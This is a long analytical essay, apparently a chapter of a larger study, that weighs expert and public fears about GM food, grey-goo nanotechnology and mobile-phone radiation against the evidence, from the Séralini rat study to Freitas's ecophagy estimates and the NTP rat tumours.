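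The other alarm came from Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France. In 2012 his team reported kidney damage and high death rates in rats that ate a Roundup-tolerant maize, and tumours in rats exposed to Roundup. The journal later retracted the paper, and another republished it in 2014, as *Advocacy Science* recounts. Séralini and his co-authors accused their critics of bias, saying the critics worked on GM patents or took money from Monsanto, which sold both Roundup and the maize.

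Séralini's rat experiment could not support its conclusions. His team put only ten rats of each sex on each diet and kept them for two years, using a strain that often gets tumours in old age. If 60 percent of such rats got tumours whatever they ate, two groups of ten would differ by three or more rats with tumours about a quarter of the time by chance. The study compared many groups on many measures, so some alarming differences were almost inevitable. A National Academies committee called the study inconclusive and its statistical analysis incorrect.

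Ten rats of each sex is also the standard group size in the 90-day tests that regulators accept. Groups that small can lead a company to miss a real harm or a critic to report one that doesn't exist.

### The scientists who deny that there is a consensus

In 2012 the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science stated that eating GM ingredients was no riskier than eating the same foods from conventionally improved crops. A year later the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility rejected the claim that scientists had reached a consensus on safety, according to *Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety*. Angelika Hilbeck and others published a version of the network's statement in a scientific journal in 2015.

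Hilbeck and her co-signatories argue that the tests lack rigour and that companies have too much influence over them. They want independent scientists to do more and better testing before anyone calls the question settled.

The National Academies committee agreed with much of this. It found the animal tests too small, and it criticised researchers for dismissing significant differences as biologically irrelevant without explaining why. It also thought someone should check for new allergies after a GM food goes on sale. An earlier National Academies report had recommended this in 2004, but twelve years later nobody had started.

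Hilbeck's group treats the imperfect tests as a reason to leave the question open, while the committee thought that several kinds of imperfect evidence pointing the same way were enough to say that no extra risk had appeared. The committee's inference seems better for large harms. Hilbeck's group is right that nobody has shown the risk of small or very slow harms to be zero, but the same is true of conventional food.

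The statement shows that scientists are not unanimous. But in Pew's survey, 88 percent of AAAS scientists thought GM food was generally safe, and there can be a consensus without the remaining 12 percent. *Rethinking progress*, a 2025 review of the debate, concludes that opponents still lack substantial scientific evidence for their health claims.

Most Americans in Pew's survey called GM food unsafe to eat. They were probably wrong, because as far as anyone can tell after thirty years, the GM food on sale is not dangerous to eat.

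### Weeds, herbicides and seed companies

Critics of GM crops were more often right about farming than about food safety. When farmers spray the same herbicide on the same fields every year, they kill the vulnerable weeds and leave any resistant ones to reproduce. Glyphosate-tolerant crops encouraged farmers to use glyphosate this way, and by 2016 weeds in many places had evolved resistance to it. Insects also became resistant to Bt crops where farmers didn't take steps to prevent it. The National Academies described resistance as a major agricultural problem.

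Several other ecological fears have not come true so far. Genes spread from GM crops to wild relatives, but the committee found no case of this damaging the environment. The crops did not reduce the overall diversity of plants and insects on farms, and fields of insect-resistant crops sometimes had more kinds of insect. The committee was less confident about these findings than about its health findings, because ecosystems are complex and long-term changes are hard to trace to one cause.

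People also disagree about what would count as damage. *Are Limits of Concern a useful concept*, a paper on environmental risk assessment, traces much of the European controversy over Bt maize to different ideas of what harm to other species means. Scientists can measure how many butterflies a field loses, but their measurements can't settle how many losses are acceptable. Experts as well as campaigners have complained. *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* describes how specialists from a network of European environmental agencies have urged the EU to improve its assessment of herbicide-resistant crops.

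Experts disagree with each other about glyphosate itself, so the dispute over it is not simply between experts and the public. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of evidence from animals. The same year, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Canada's health agency objected that the WHO classification ignored how much glyphosate people are exposed to. Exposure explains only part of the disagreement, because the European authority was also less convinced than the cancer agency that glyphosate can cause cancer at all.

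The economic record is also mixed. GM soybeans, cotton and maize have generally made money for the farmers who planted them, though small farmers often need credit and affordable supplies to keep benefiting. Insect-resistant crops reduced losses to pests and probably reduced insecticide poisonings. But the committee saw no sign that GM crops had made American yields rise faster than before, although some promoters had led people to expect that they would.

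Whether seed companies have too much power is a question about markets and law, and toxicologists have no special authority on it.

### How much opponents know

One popular explanation of the gap is that opponents of GM food don't understand the science. In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested this by surveying representative samples in the United States, France and Germany. They compared how much people knew about science, how well they thought they understood GM food, and how strongly they opposed it. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, the most extreme opponents knew the least but rated their own understanding highly.

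Later research supports part of this. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* tested people with five factual questions and asked how confident they were in their knowledge. About 21 percent of the most confident people were extremely negative about GM cattle, compared with 10 to 14 percent of the less confident. Still, most of the very confident people were not extreme opponents.

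An earlier survey, reported in *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, found nearly the opposite. People who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food was safe. Both results could be true if strong supporters are also very sure of themselves. The title of a 2023 study, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, suggests that they are. If so, a survey's overall result would depend on how many strong supporters and strong opponents it included.

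One study reported that many opponents of GM food were moral absolutists, who would reject it whatever its risks and benefits. In follow-up studies, however, most people classified as absolutists had misunderstood the key question or could not give a valid answer to it.

Fernbach's result is about the most extreme opponents, so it can't explain why more than half of American adults called GM food unsafe. Ignorance of genetics also has little bearing on whether someone is right about resistant weeds or seed patents.

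### The rules in 2026

European governments have been much more cautious about GM crops than the US government. According to *Could global norms enable definition of sustainable farming systems*, 19 of the EU's 27 countries had full or partial bans on them. But in June 2026 the EU loosened its rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques", which make targeted changes to a plant's own DNA or add genes from plants it could breed with. The European Commission had proposed the change in 2023, arguing that a 2001 law had not kept up with the science. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

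The regulation divides these plants into two categories, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. NGT-1 plants have only a few changes, all of a kind that conventional breeding could produce. Once officials verify this, they will treat the plants like conventional ones, except that seed bags must carry a label. NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and full labelling. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or make insecticides cannot qualify as NGT-1, so these traits, which dominate existing GM farming, will remain under the stricter rules.

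Opponents have already challenged the EU's new GMO rules in court. Slovakia is suing the European Parliament and Council, according to the campaign site GMWatch (*Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). Eight companies that avoid GM ingredients and four farming associations filed a separate case on 21 September 2026. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, told the German newspaper taz (*Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*) that sorting plants by the number of DNA letters changed was misleading, because even a small change can greatly affect how a plant works.

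The National Academies committee would probably agree with Winter about small changes. It wanted regulators to choose which plants to test based on their new characteristics and the harm these might do, regardless of how the breeder produced them. Under that approach, some NGT-1 plants and some conventionally bred ones would need safety tests.

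## Did the public ever fear grey goo?

Most of the alarm about grey goo came from engineers, scientists and commentators, and surveys from the 2000s suggest that much of the public had barely heard of nanotechnology. Grey goo still appears on the usual list of technologies that alarmed the public more than the experts. Unlike GM food, which people have eaten for thirty years, it has no safety record, good or bad, because nobody has ever built a self-replicating nanomachine.

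### How the warning spread

The physicist Freeman Dyson was perhaps one of the first to raise the subject, in a 1972 lecture quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). The idea became better known through the American engineer Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build products by putting molecules together in chosen positions. One assembler would take far too long to make anything visible, so the first would have to build copies of itself. Drexler hoped for cheap goods and cures for most diseases, but he also warned that replicators able to feed on living things could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days.

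Joy (2000) took this warning to the readers of *Wired* magazine in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Markoff (2000) described him as "breaking ranks" with a usually optimistic industry. Physicists had once convinced Joy that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 another physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and Joy concluded that assemblers were quite likely within 20 years. He thought the public was not worried enough. People were already uneasy about GM food, he wrote, but nobody had widely publicised the dangers of self-replicating technologies.

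Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many campaign groups to the subject. One of them, the Canada-based ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Michael Crichton then used the idea for his novel *Prey* (2002), in which, according to University of Toronto Magazine, swarms of tiny evolving robots infect people. Dyson was sceptical about the novel's villains in his review, according to *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*.

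In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. In *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies*, a summary for the French embassy in London, Prost (2004) attributed the worry to Charles having read *Prey*. Charles wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004 that he had never used the term "grey goo" and did not believe self-replicating robots would devour the planet.

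By then the British government had asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look into nanotechnology. A member of their working group complained in Physics World that hardly a week passed without another scare story or supposed breakthrough. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for urgent research on how nanoparticles, the very small particles that manufacturers were already putting into products, affect health and the environment. In an annex on self-replicating robots, the working group reported finding no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could build them.

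### From one machine to the whole biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas, a researcher at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to calculate what grey goo could do. He started with the simplest machine he thought could digest living matter. It had about 70 million atoms, weighed 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and took about 100 seconds to copy itself. He estimated that living things contain enough carbon to make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of these machines.

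The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first machine, which takes about 109 doublings to reach. If every machine copies itself every 100 seconds, that takes 10,900 seconds, or about three hours. Almost all the damage happens at the end. After 82 minutes the machines together weigh about a gram, and 100 minutes later they have consumed everything alive.

Bacteria also grow by doubling, the fastest every 15 to 20 minutes. They have not consumed everything on Earth because each kind can digest only certain foods and survive only in certain conditions. The three-hour figure assumes that every machine always has food, energy and a way to get rid of its heat. Freitas went on to ask what would happen when machines lacked these.

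### What would slow the machines down

The machines would first have to reach the material they consume. The wind would take weeks to carry them from a single release point to the far side of the Earth. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could shorten this to about 40 minutes, but that would be a deliberate attack rather than a laboratory accident.

The replicators would also run short of sulphur. Drexler's designs contained 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2 percent. Freitas calculated that waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. At that rate, the same 109 doublings would take about five days instead of three hours. A better design might need less sulphur.

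Energy would also limit the machines. Rock contains too little usable energy for them to consume the Earth's crust. Living matter contains much more, but diamond-like machines would store more energy than the plants and animals they were made from, so the replicators might run out of fuel before converting it all.

Waste heat sets the tightest limit on how fast the replicators could spread. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of them would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. The last doubling would convert half the biosphere. Doing that in 100 seconds would release heat more than 10,000 times as fast as the Earth's surface absorbs sunlight, which would burn the biomass the replicators need. To avoid boiling the water in that biomass, they would have to spread the last doubling over nearly two weeks. If they kept global warming to about 4°C,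 which Freitas thought was near the level that people would immediately notice, the whole process would take about 20 months.

Freitas concluded that grey goo would be either hot enough to detect or slow enough to fight. But most of the defences he described were swarms of protective nanorobots, which nobody could build either. Joy argued that such a shield would itself be too dangerous to deploy, an objection that Freitas and Merkle discuss. In one of Freitas's own scenarios, there would also be little time to respond, because airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide could go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. He hoped that better dust monitors would catch them earlier.

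These calculations don't show that grey goo is physically impossible. Freitas thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing one would take a long and deliberate effort. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building self-replicating machines that could forage for themselves, along with satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

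The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers could not work. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, so he argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control it, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit in the space. He also said the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not let go in the right place.

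Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and let ordinary chemical forces join them. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can assemble complicated products.

The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry could not make the steel, silicon and other materials Drexler had promised. Drexler said his machines would need neither water nor enzymes.

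Bacteria are microscopic and copy themselves, so Smalley could not object to self-replication in general. He argued against dry, diamond-like machines that could build almost anything, and his case was fairly strong because Drexler had calculations but no working device. Still, nobody has tried every possible design, so the failure to build such a machine is weaker evidence than a proof that it can't exist.

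Drexler then gave up the assumption that had made grey goo seem like a natural accident. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, announced the paper in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) as an answer to the "overactive fear" of grey goo. Drexler and Phoenix proposed nanofactories, in which molecular machines would stay fixed in place like equipment on a production line. A nanofactory could make parts for a second nanofactory, so production could still grow very quickly. But it would depend on people for prepared materials and could not spread through a forest and consume it.

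Phoenix and Drexler's argument removes the commercial reason for building free-living replicators. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they still accepted that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics. They wanted governments to prohibit such replicators, but thought nanotechnology weapons were a more pressing danger. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" but added that advanced nanotechnology raised other serious concerns. He complained that an Australian newspaper had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear, and two sentences later had described his fear of weapons.

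### What people said when pollsters asked

In January 2004, less than a year after the headlines about Prince Charles, pollsters questioned about 1,000 British people for the Royal Society's report. Only 29 percent had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 percent could offer some definition of it. Among those who could, 68 percent thought it would improve life and 4 percent thought it would make life worse.

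Terre Satterfield and colleagues found much the same in a 2009 meta-analysis, which pooled 22 earlier surveys. More than half of the respondents said they knew nothing about nanotechnology. People who expected the benefits to exceed the risks outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one, and about 44 percent were unsure. *Public perception of nanotechnology* (Burri and Bellucci, 2007) described the American public as rather enthusiastic and the Swiss citizens in its discussion groups as pragmatic.

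Experts and the public still disagreed somewhat about the risks of nanotechnology. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) asked 375 lay people and 46 experts in Switzerland to rate the risks of 20 uses of nanotechnology from short descriptions. Michael Siegrist told Nanowerk (2007) that the lay people rated the risks significantly higher. But both groups thought asbestos was much riskier than any of the 20 uses, so the lay people's higher ratings hardly amount to panic. The researchers also recruited whichever experts were convenient, so those 46 may not have been typical.

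The best comparison comes from the United States, where Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put identically worded questions to 1,015 randomly sampled adults and 363 leading nanotechnology researchers. More than 30 percent of the scientists were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20 percent of the public, and 20 percent of the scientists were concerned about pollution, compared with 15 percent of the public, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007).

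The public was more worried than experts were about the other five harms on the list, which were loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. The question about robots comes closest to testing whether people feared grey goo more than experts did. But it didn't ask whether the robots would destroy all life, and the interviewer had to suggest the danger first. Someone who has never thought about nanotechnology can agree on the telephone that it might lead to dangerous robots without worrying about them afterwards. Dietram Scheufele, who led the study, said that nanotechnology was not on the public's "radar".

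Smalley did find some people who were frightened. In 2003, before a talk to about 700 schoolchildren in Houston, he read the 30 best entries in an essay competition about nanotechnology. He wrote that nearly half the writers assumed self-replicating nanorobots were possible, and that most were deeply worried about them. He blamed Drexler for scaring children. The essays show that the warning had reached some people outside the field, but the best work of keen science pupils can't establish what the general public felt.

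### The Oxford survey of 2008

Chemists such as Smalley were not the only specialists with an opinion. In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked people at a conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers for nanotechnology and superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) were:

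| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

An accidental release of grey goo would belong in the second row, so the respondents thought an accident much less dangerous than deliberate weapons. They thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to cause human extinction, and more likely to kill a million people. In the eighteen years since, AI has advanced a great deal while Drexler's assemblers remain hypothetical, so these estimates would have been a poor guide to which technology to prepare for first.

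In 2008, the 5 percent for AI probably deserved no more trust than the 5 percent for nanotechnology. Both were guesses about machines nobody had built, made by people who had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt. The slow progress of nanotechnology has not shown its estimate to be wrong, because the estimates run to 2100, and it has no bearing on the estimate for AI.

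The survey makes it harder to say that experts were calm about nanotechnology. Chemists mostly doubted that the machines could work, but researchers who study catastrophes put a substantial probability on disaster.

### A fear that nobody tested

Researchers could test the fear of GM food by looking for illness in people who ate it. But nobody has built the free-living replicator Drexler warned about, so nobody has observed whether it would spread, starve or overheat.

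Joy thought assemblers were quite likely by about 2020, and they did not arrive. His error about the date is very little evidence about how dangerous an assembler would be. The worry about self-replication has since returned in biology, with warnings about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

Smalley's objections and Freitas's calculations are good reasons to think that the original three-hour disaster could not happen. But they are theoretical arguments, and showing that the warning was a false alarm would take later evidence. Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines it described, so grey goo should be left out when calculating how often feared technologies turned out to be dangerous, which leaves nuclear power, GM food and mobile phones.

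## Does mobile-phone radiation cause harm, and who thought it did?

Researchers have been able to test the fear of mobile-phone radiation far more thoroughly than the fear of grey goo, because billions of people have held phones against their heads for years. The main worry is that phones cause brain cancer. Some people also believe that phones, Wi-Fi or masts give them headaches or disturb their sleep, and in 2020 some blamed masts for COVID-19.

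Elwood and Karipidis (2026) write in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* that people have worried about electromagnetic fields for as long as they have used them. In a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission published in 2010, 46 percent of people in the EU were fairly or very concerned about the health risks of these fields, which come from power lines as well as mobile phones. Health agencies were mostly less concerned. But pollsters have rarely asked experts and the public the same question, so the size of this gap is much less certain than the size of the gap over GM food.

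### Why physicists expected no cancer

Radio waves deliver energy in packets called photons, and each photon's energy depends only on the wave's frequency. A photon from a phone transmitting at 900 megahertz carries about 0.000004 electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single particles. Breaking a typical chemical bond takes 3 or 4 electronvolts, about a million times as much. X-ray photons carry thousands of electronvolts, so they can damage DNA directly. A stronger transmitter sends out more photons but not more energetic ones, and a molecule practically never absorbs the million or so at once that it would need to break a bond. Even at 26 gigahertz, one of 5G's highest frequencies, a photon carries only about a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt.

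Radio waves heat the body, much as a microwave oven heats food. Researchers measure the dose in watts absorbed per kilogram of body weight. Australia's limit for the public is 0.08 watts per kilogram, averaged over the whole body, according to *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer in rats* (2026), a commentary by the country's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA. A resting adult's metabolism produces roughly 15 times that much heat.

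The photon argument rules out only one way of causing harm. Photons from mains electricity have far less energy than a phone's, yet mains current can stop a heart, because its electric field pushes charged particles through nerve and muscle cells. A phone's field reverses direction nearly two billion times a second, too fast for nerves to respond. Still, asbestos causes cancer without emitting any radiation, and radio waves might conceivably cause it by some route nobody has thought of.

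Scientists have looked for such a route in cells. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 225 studies of genetic damage, which found that larger doses did not do more damage and that better studies found smaller effects. But Henry Lai, a researcher at the University of Washington, keeps a list of 367 papers on oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage in cells, and 89 percent of them found significant effects, according to *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*. That percentage is hard to interpret, because researchers who find nothing are less likely to publish.

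### Asking patients about their phones

The quickest way to study a rare cancer is a case-control study, in which researchers ask patients and healthy people about their past and compare the answers. Interphone, the largest such study of mobile phones, covered 13 countries, and its main results appeared in 2010. It included 2,708 people with glioma, an often deadly brain tumour, and 2,409 with meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the brain's lining.

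Regular phone users in the Interphone study had 19 percent lower odds of glioma than other people, but the tenth of users who reported the most time on calls had 40 percent higher odds. Both results may be misleading. Phones presumably don't prevent brain tumours, and the lower figure probably arose because healthy phone users were more willing to take part than healthy people who didn't use phones.

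The higher figure may come from recall bias. Someone with a brain tumour has reason to search their memory for a cause, and may overestimate how much they used a phone. Researchers who compared people's memories with phone companies' records found that patients and healthy people made different errors, according to *Use of Mobile Phones and Radiofrequency-Emitting Devices in the COSMOS-France Cohort*. Some of Interphone's heaviest users also reported implausibly long hours on the phone.

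Patients' memories of which ear they used may also be biased. Some studies found no overall increase in tumours, but found more than expected on the side where patients remembered holding the phone and fewer on the other side. Using a phone on one side can't protect the other side of the head, so Karipidis and colleagues take this as a sign that patients over-reported using the phone on the side where their tumour grew.

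*Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence* defends these surveys by arguing that random errors in memory would hide a real risk rather than create a false one. That is generally true, but recall bias is a systematic error.

Some specialists did conclude that phones cause tumours. Lennart Hardell's group in Sweden ran its own case-control studies. In *Tumour risk associated with use of cellular telephones or cordless desktop telephones*, the group reported that every type of phone it studied was associated with more brain tumours, especially after ten years. These studies also relied on patients' memories.

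### Following people before they fall ill

Researchers can avoid recall bias by recording phone use first and waiting to see who gets a tumour. A Danish study used the records of 420,095 phone subscribers. After about eight years, their rate of brain tumours was the same as everyone else's, with a margin of error of about 10 percent, according to a table in *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer*. But a subscription doesn't show how much someone talks on the phone. The researchers also had no data on who used company phones, so they counted those users as non-subscribers, which would make a real difference harder to see.

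The Million Women Study asked British women about their phone use. By its 2022 update, it had followed about 776,000 women for an average of 14 years. Those who had ever used a mobile phone were 3 percent less likely to develop a brain tumour than those who never had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few of these middle-aged women were heavy callers.

Researchers designed COSMOS, a study in six European countries, to answer both objections. In Sweden and Finland, for example, they recruited phone companies' customers, deliberately including many heavy users, and got permission to see their call records (*Long-term effect of mobile phone use on sleep quality*). The 2024 results covered more than 250,000 people and showed no increase in brain cancer, according to Pappas's *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (2026). Only 149 people had developed a glioma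 after about seven years, so COSMOS could still have missed a modest increase.

National cancer statistics cover many more tumours. If half of all adults had used a phone for ten years and this raised their risk of glioma by 50 percent, the total number of gliomas would rise by 25 percent, which would show up in cancer registries. Karipidis and colleagues cite three simulation studies which found that recorded national rates were incompatible with a risk more than 1.5 times normal after ten years. In Australia, brain cancer has not become more common in 20 years, although people use wireless devices far more. But if phones raised long-term users' risk by only 5 percent, the national total would rise by 2.5 percent, and changes in diagnosis could easily hide that.

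### The review of human studies

The WHO commissioned 12 reviews of the effects of radio waves. Karipidis and colleagues wrote the main one on human cancer, which covered 63 papers with participants from 22 countries. They estimated that phone users had 1.01 times the glioma risk of other people, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.13. Risk did not increase with years of use or hours of calls. They concluded with "moderate certainty" that phones do not cause brain tumours.

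The evidence is weaker for some groups. For brain tumours in children and young people, the interval ran from 0.74 to 1.51, which does not rule out a substantial increase in risk. The reviewers found no eligible studies of brain tumours or leukaemia in adults who lived near masts, and expected none on 5G phones, which were too new.

Seven critics, including Frank, Moskowitz and Hardell, responded in a letter, *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*. They belong to the International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields (ICBE-EMF), a group of scientists who think the existing exposure limits are unsafe. In *New Publication* (2025), ICBE-EMF claims that many flaws in the review combined to understate the risk. The reviewers answered in *Response to the letter from members of the ICBE-EMF* that they had been comprehensive, and that they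 had rated their certainty as only moderate because the studies had limitations.

Among people who had used phones for ten years or more, the review's least bias-prone studies found a relative glioma risk of 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.05. They did not show the higher risk we would expect if bias were hiding a real danger.

### What "possibly carcinogenic" means

In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B). Newspapers reported this widely, and campaigners still quote it.

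IARC's categories describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Group 2B is one step below "probably carcinogenic", the category IARC gave glyphosate. For radio waves, its panel found limited evidence in humans, limited evidence in animals and weak support from studies of mechanisms. According to Karipidis and colleagues, two large case-control studies that linked phones to tumours influenced the decision most. The panel could not dismiss their results, even though recall bias was possible.

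Most of the large cohort results came later. IARC's advisers recommended a new assessment in 2019 and again in 2024, according to *News & Comment* in Microwave News, a specialist newsletter that has long criticised official reassurances. The meeting that IARC (2026) announced for October 2027 will cover lead and cadmium, so the label will probably remain for some time.

### The tumours in rats

The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) spent more than $30 million on the study that worried scientists most. It exposed rats to radio waves for about nine hours a day for two years, starting before birth, at whole-body doses of 1.5, 3 or 6 watts per kilogram. The highest dose was 75 times Australia's limit for the public. The most striking finding in the final report, published in 2018, was heart schwannomas, tumors that grow from the cells around nerves. The table shows the results for male rats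 exposed to one of the two phone signals tested, beside those of a later Japanese experiment.

| Male rats | Dose (watts per kilogram) | Number of rats | Heart schwannomas | Brain gliomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP, control | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| NTP | 1.5 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| NTP | 3 | 90 | 3 | 0 |
| NTP | 6 | 90 | 6 | 3 |
| Japan, ordinary cages | 0 | 70 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan, transmitter off | 0 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
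| Japan, transmitter on | 4 | 68 | 1 | 1 |

If radio waves had no effect, six tumours occurring at random among 180 rats would all be in the exposed group about 1.4 percent of the time. An expert panel called the heart tumours "clear evidence" of a link with cancer, according to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*. But the NTP had examined many organs in both sexes of two species, so it could expect a few results that unlikely by chance. It called the evidence in female rats and in mice equivocal.

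The exposed male rats also outlived the controls. According to ARPANSA, between 50 and 62 percent of them survived to the end of the study, compared with 28 percent of the controls. Rats tend to get these tumours late in life, so the controls had less time to develop them.

Another of the WHO's reviews gave the animal evidence much more weight. In *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 studies and expressed "high" certainty that radio waves increased gliomas and, in male rats, heart schwannomas. They also warned that using animal results to estimate the risk to people is particularly complex.

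Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) objected in *Spotlight on "Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer"* (2025) that the reviewers counted an effect as real if a single study found a significant increase, whatever the other studies found. That approach is likely to produce false positives. If 20 studies each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. For one type of liver tumour, only 1 of 16 studies found an increase, yet the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

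In *Methodologically solid and analytically rigorous*, Mevissen's team replied to a similar critique by Karipidis and others, saying that the critics had mischaracterised the review as ignoring part of the evidence. Microwave News reports in *Systematic Review Pointing to Cancer Risk Downloaded Some 28,000 Times in 2025* (2026) that Mevissen also told a Swiss journalist that the WHO had tried to manipulate her team's work. The newsletter also points out that Karipidis is vice-chair of the commission that sets widely used exposure limits, and that the BfS is the commission's main sponsor. Those ties are a reason to check their arguments carefully, but the objection about false positives is still sound.

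### The experiment repeated

In January 2026, teams in Japan and Korea published partial repeats of the NTP's rat experiment. The Japanese paper, *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (Imaida, Kawabe et al., 2026), reported one heart schwannoma in each of its three groups. The Korean team found no increase in tumours either. ARPANSA concluded that Mevissen's ratings would have to change.

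Critics replied that the new experiments were too small. Joel Moskowitz of the University of California, Berkeley, told Microwave News that the experiments could not refute the NTP's result. He has a point. If radiation did cause the NTP's heart tumours, about three of the 68 exposed Japanese rats should have developed them at a dose of 4 watts per kilogram, but there was still about a one-in-five chance of seeing one or none. Imaida and colleagues accept that they could have missed a very small increase.

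According to the newsletter, the Japanese team also quietly dropped a planned group at 6 watts per kilogram, the dose at which the NTP saw most of its tumours. The published paper argues that this dose warms rats enough to affect tumours by itself. If so, the NTP's result could be real but have little relevance to phones, which warm the body far less. Two repeat studies failed to reproduce the NTP's finding, which makes it considerably less convincing, though larger groups would have given a clearer answer.

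### People who feel the fields

Some people report headaches, tiredness or burning skin when they are near a phone or mast. Researchers can test in an afternoon whether the radiation causes these symptoms. They seat a volunteer beside a hidden transmitter, switch it on for some sessions and off for others, and ask how the volunteer feels. In a double-blind trial, neither the volunteer nor the staff in the room know when it is on.

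In 2010, James Rubin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed 46 experiments that exposed volunteers to real and fake electromagnetic fields. The experiments included 1,175 people who considered themselves sensitive to the fields. The review found no reliable evidence that these volunteers could detect the fields or that real fields gave them more symptoms than fake ones. Many volunteers felt ill when they merely believed the transmitter was on. The symptoms are real, but expecting harm seems to cause them. Short trials can't exclude an effect that takes months, though many of the volunteers said they normally reacted within minutes or hours.

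### The attacks on 5G masts

Early in 2020, a rumour spread online that 5G masts caused COVID-19 or weakened people's resistance to it. Radio waves are invisible and residents rarely choose where a mast goes, so masts already had some features that risk researchers associate with dread and unknown risk. That spring, arsonists attacked dozens of masts in Britain, including one that served a temporary hospital for COVID-19 patients in Birmingham, and people abused and threatened telephone engineers.

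The rumour was false. A virus can't travel on radio waves, and COVID-19 spread quickly in places without 5G. The arsonists were a tiny minority, so the attacks are poor evidence of how worried most people were, but they do show that a mistaken fear can do harm.

### A new American inquiry

The US government has reopened the question, mostly for reasons other than new findings. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has linked phone radiation to cancer and neurological damage. In January 2026 his department announced a study, and the Food and Drug Administration removed some web pages that had called phones safe, according to Newsmax's *HHS to Launch Study on Cellphone Radiation Health Risks* (2026). Other government pages still said there was no credible evidence of harm, and the National Cancer Institute's position remained that the evidence did not suggest phones cause cancer.

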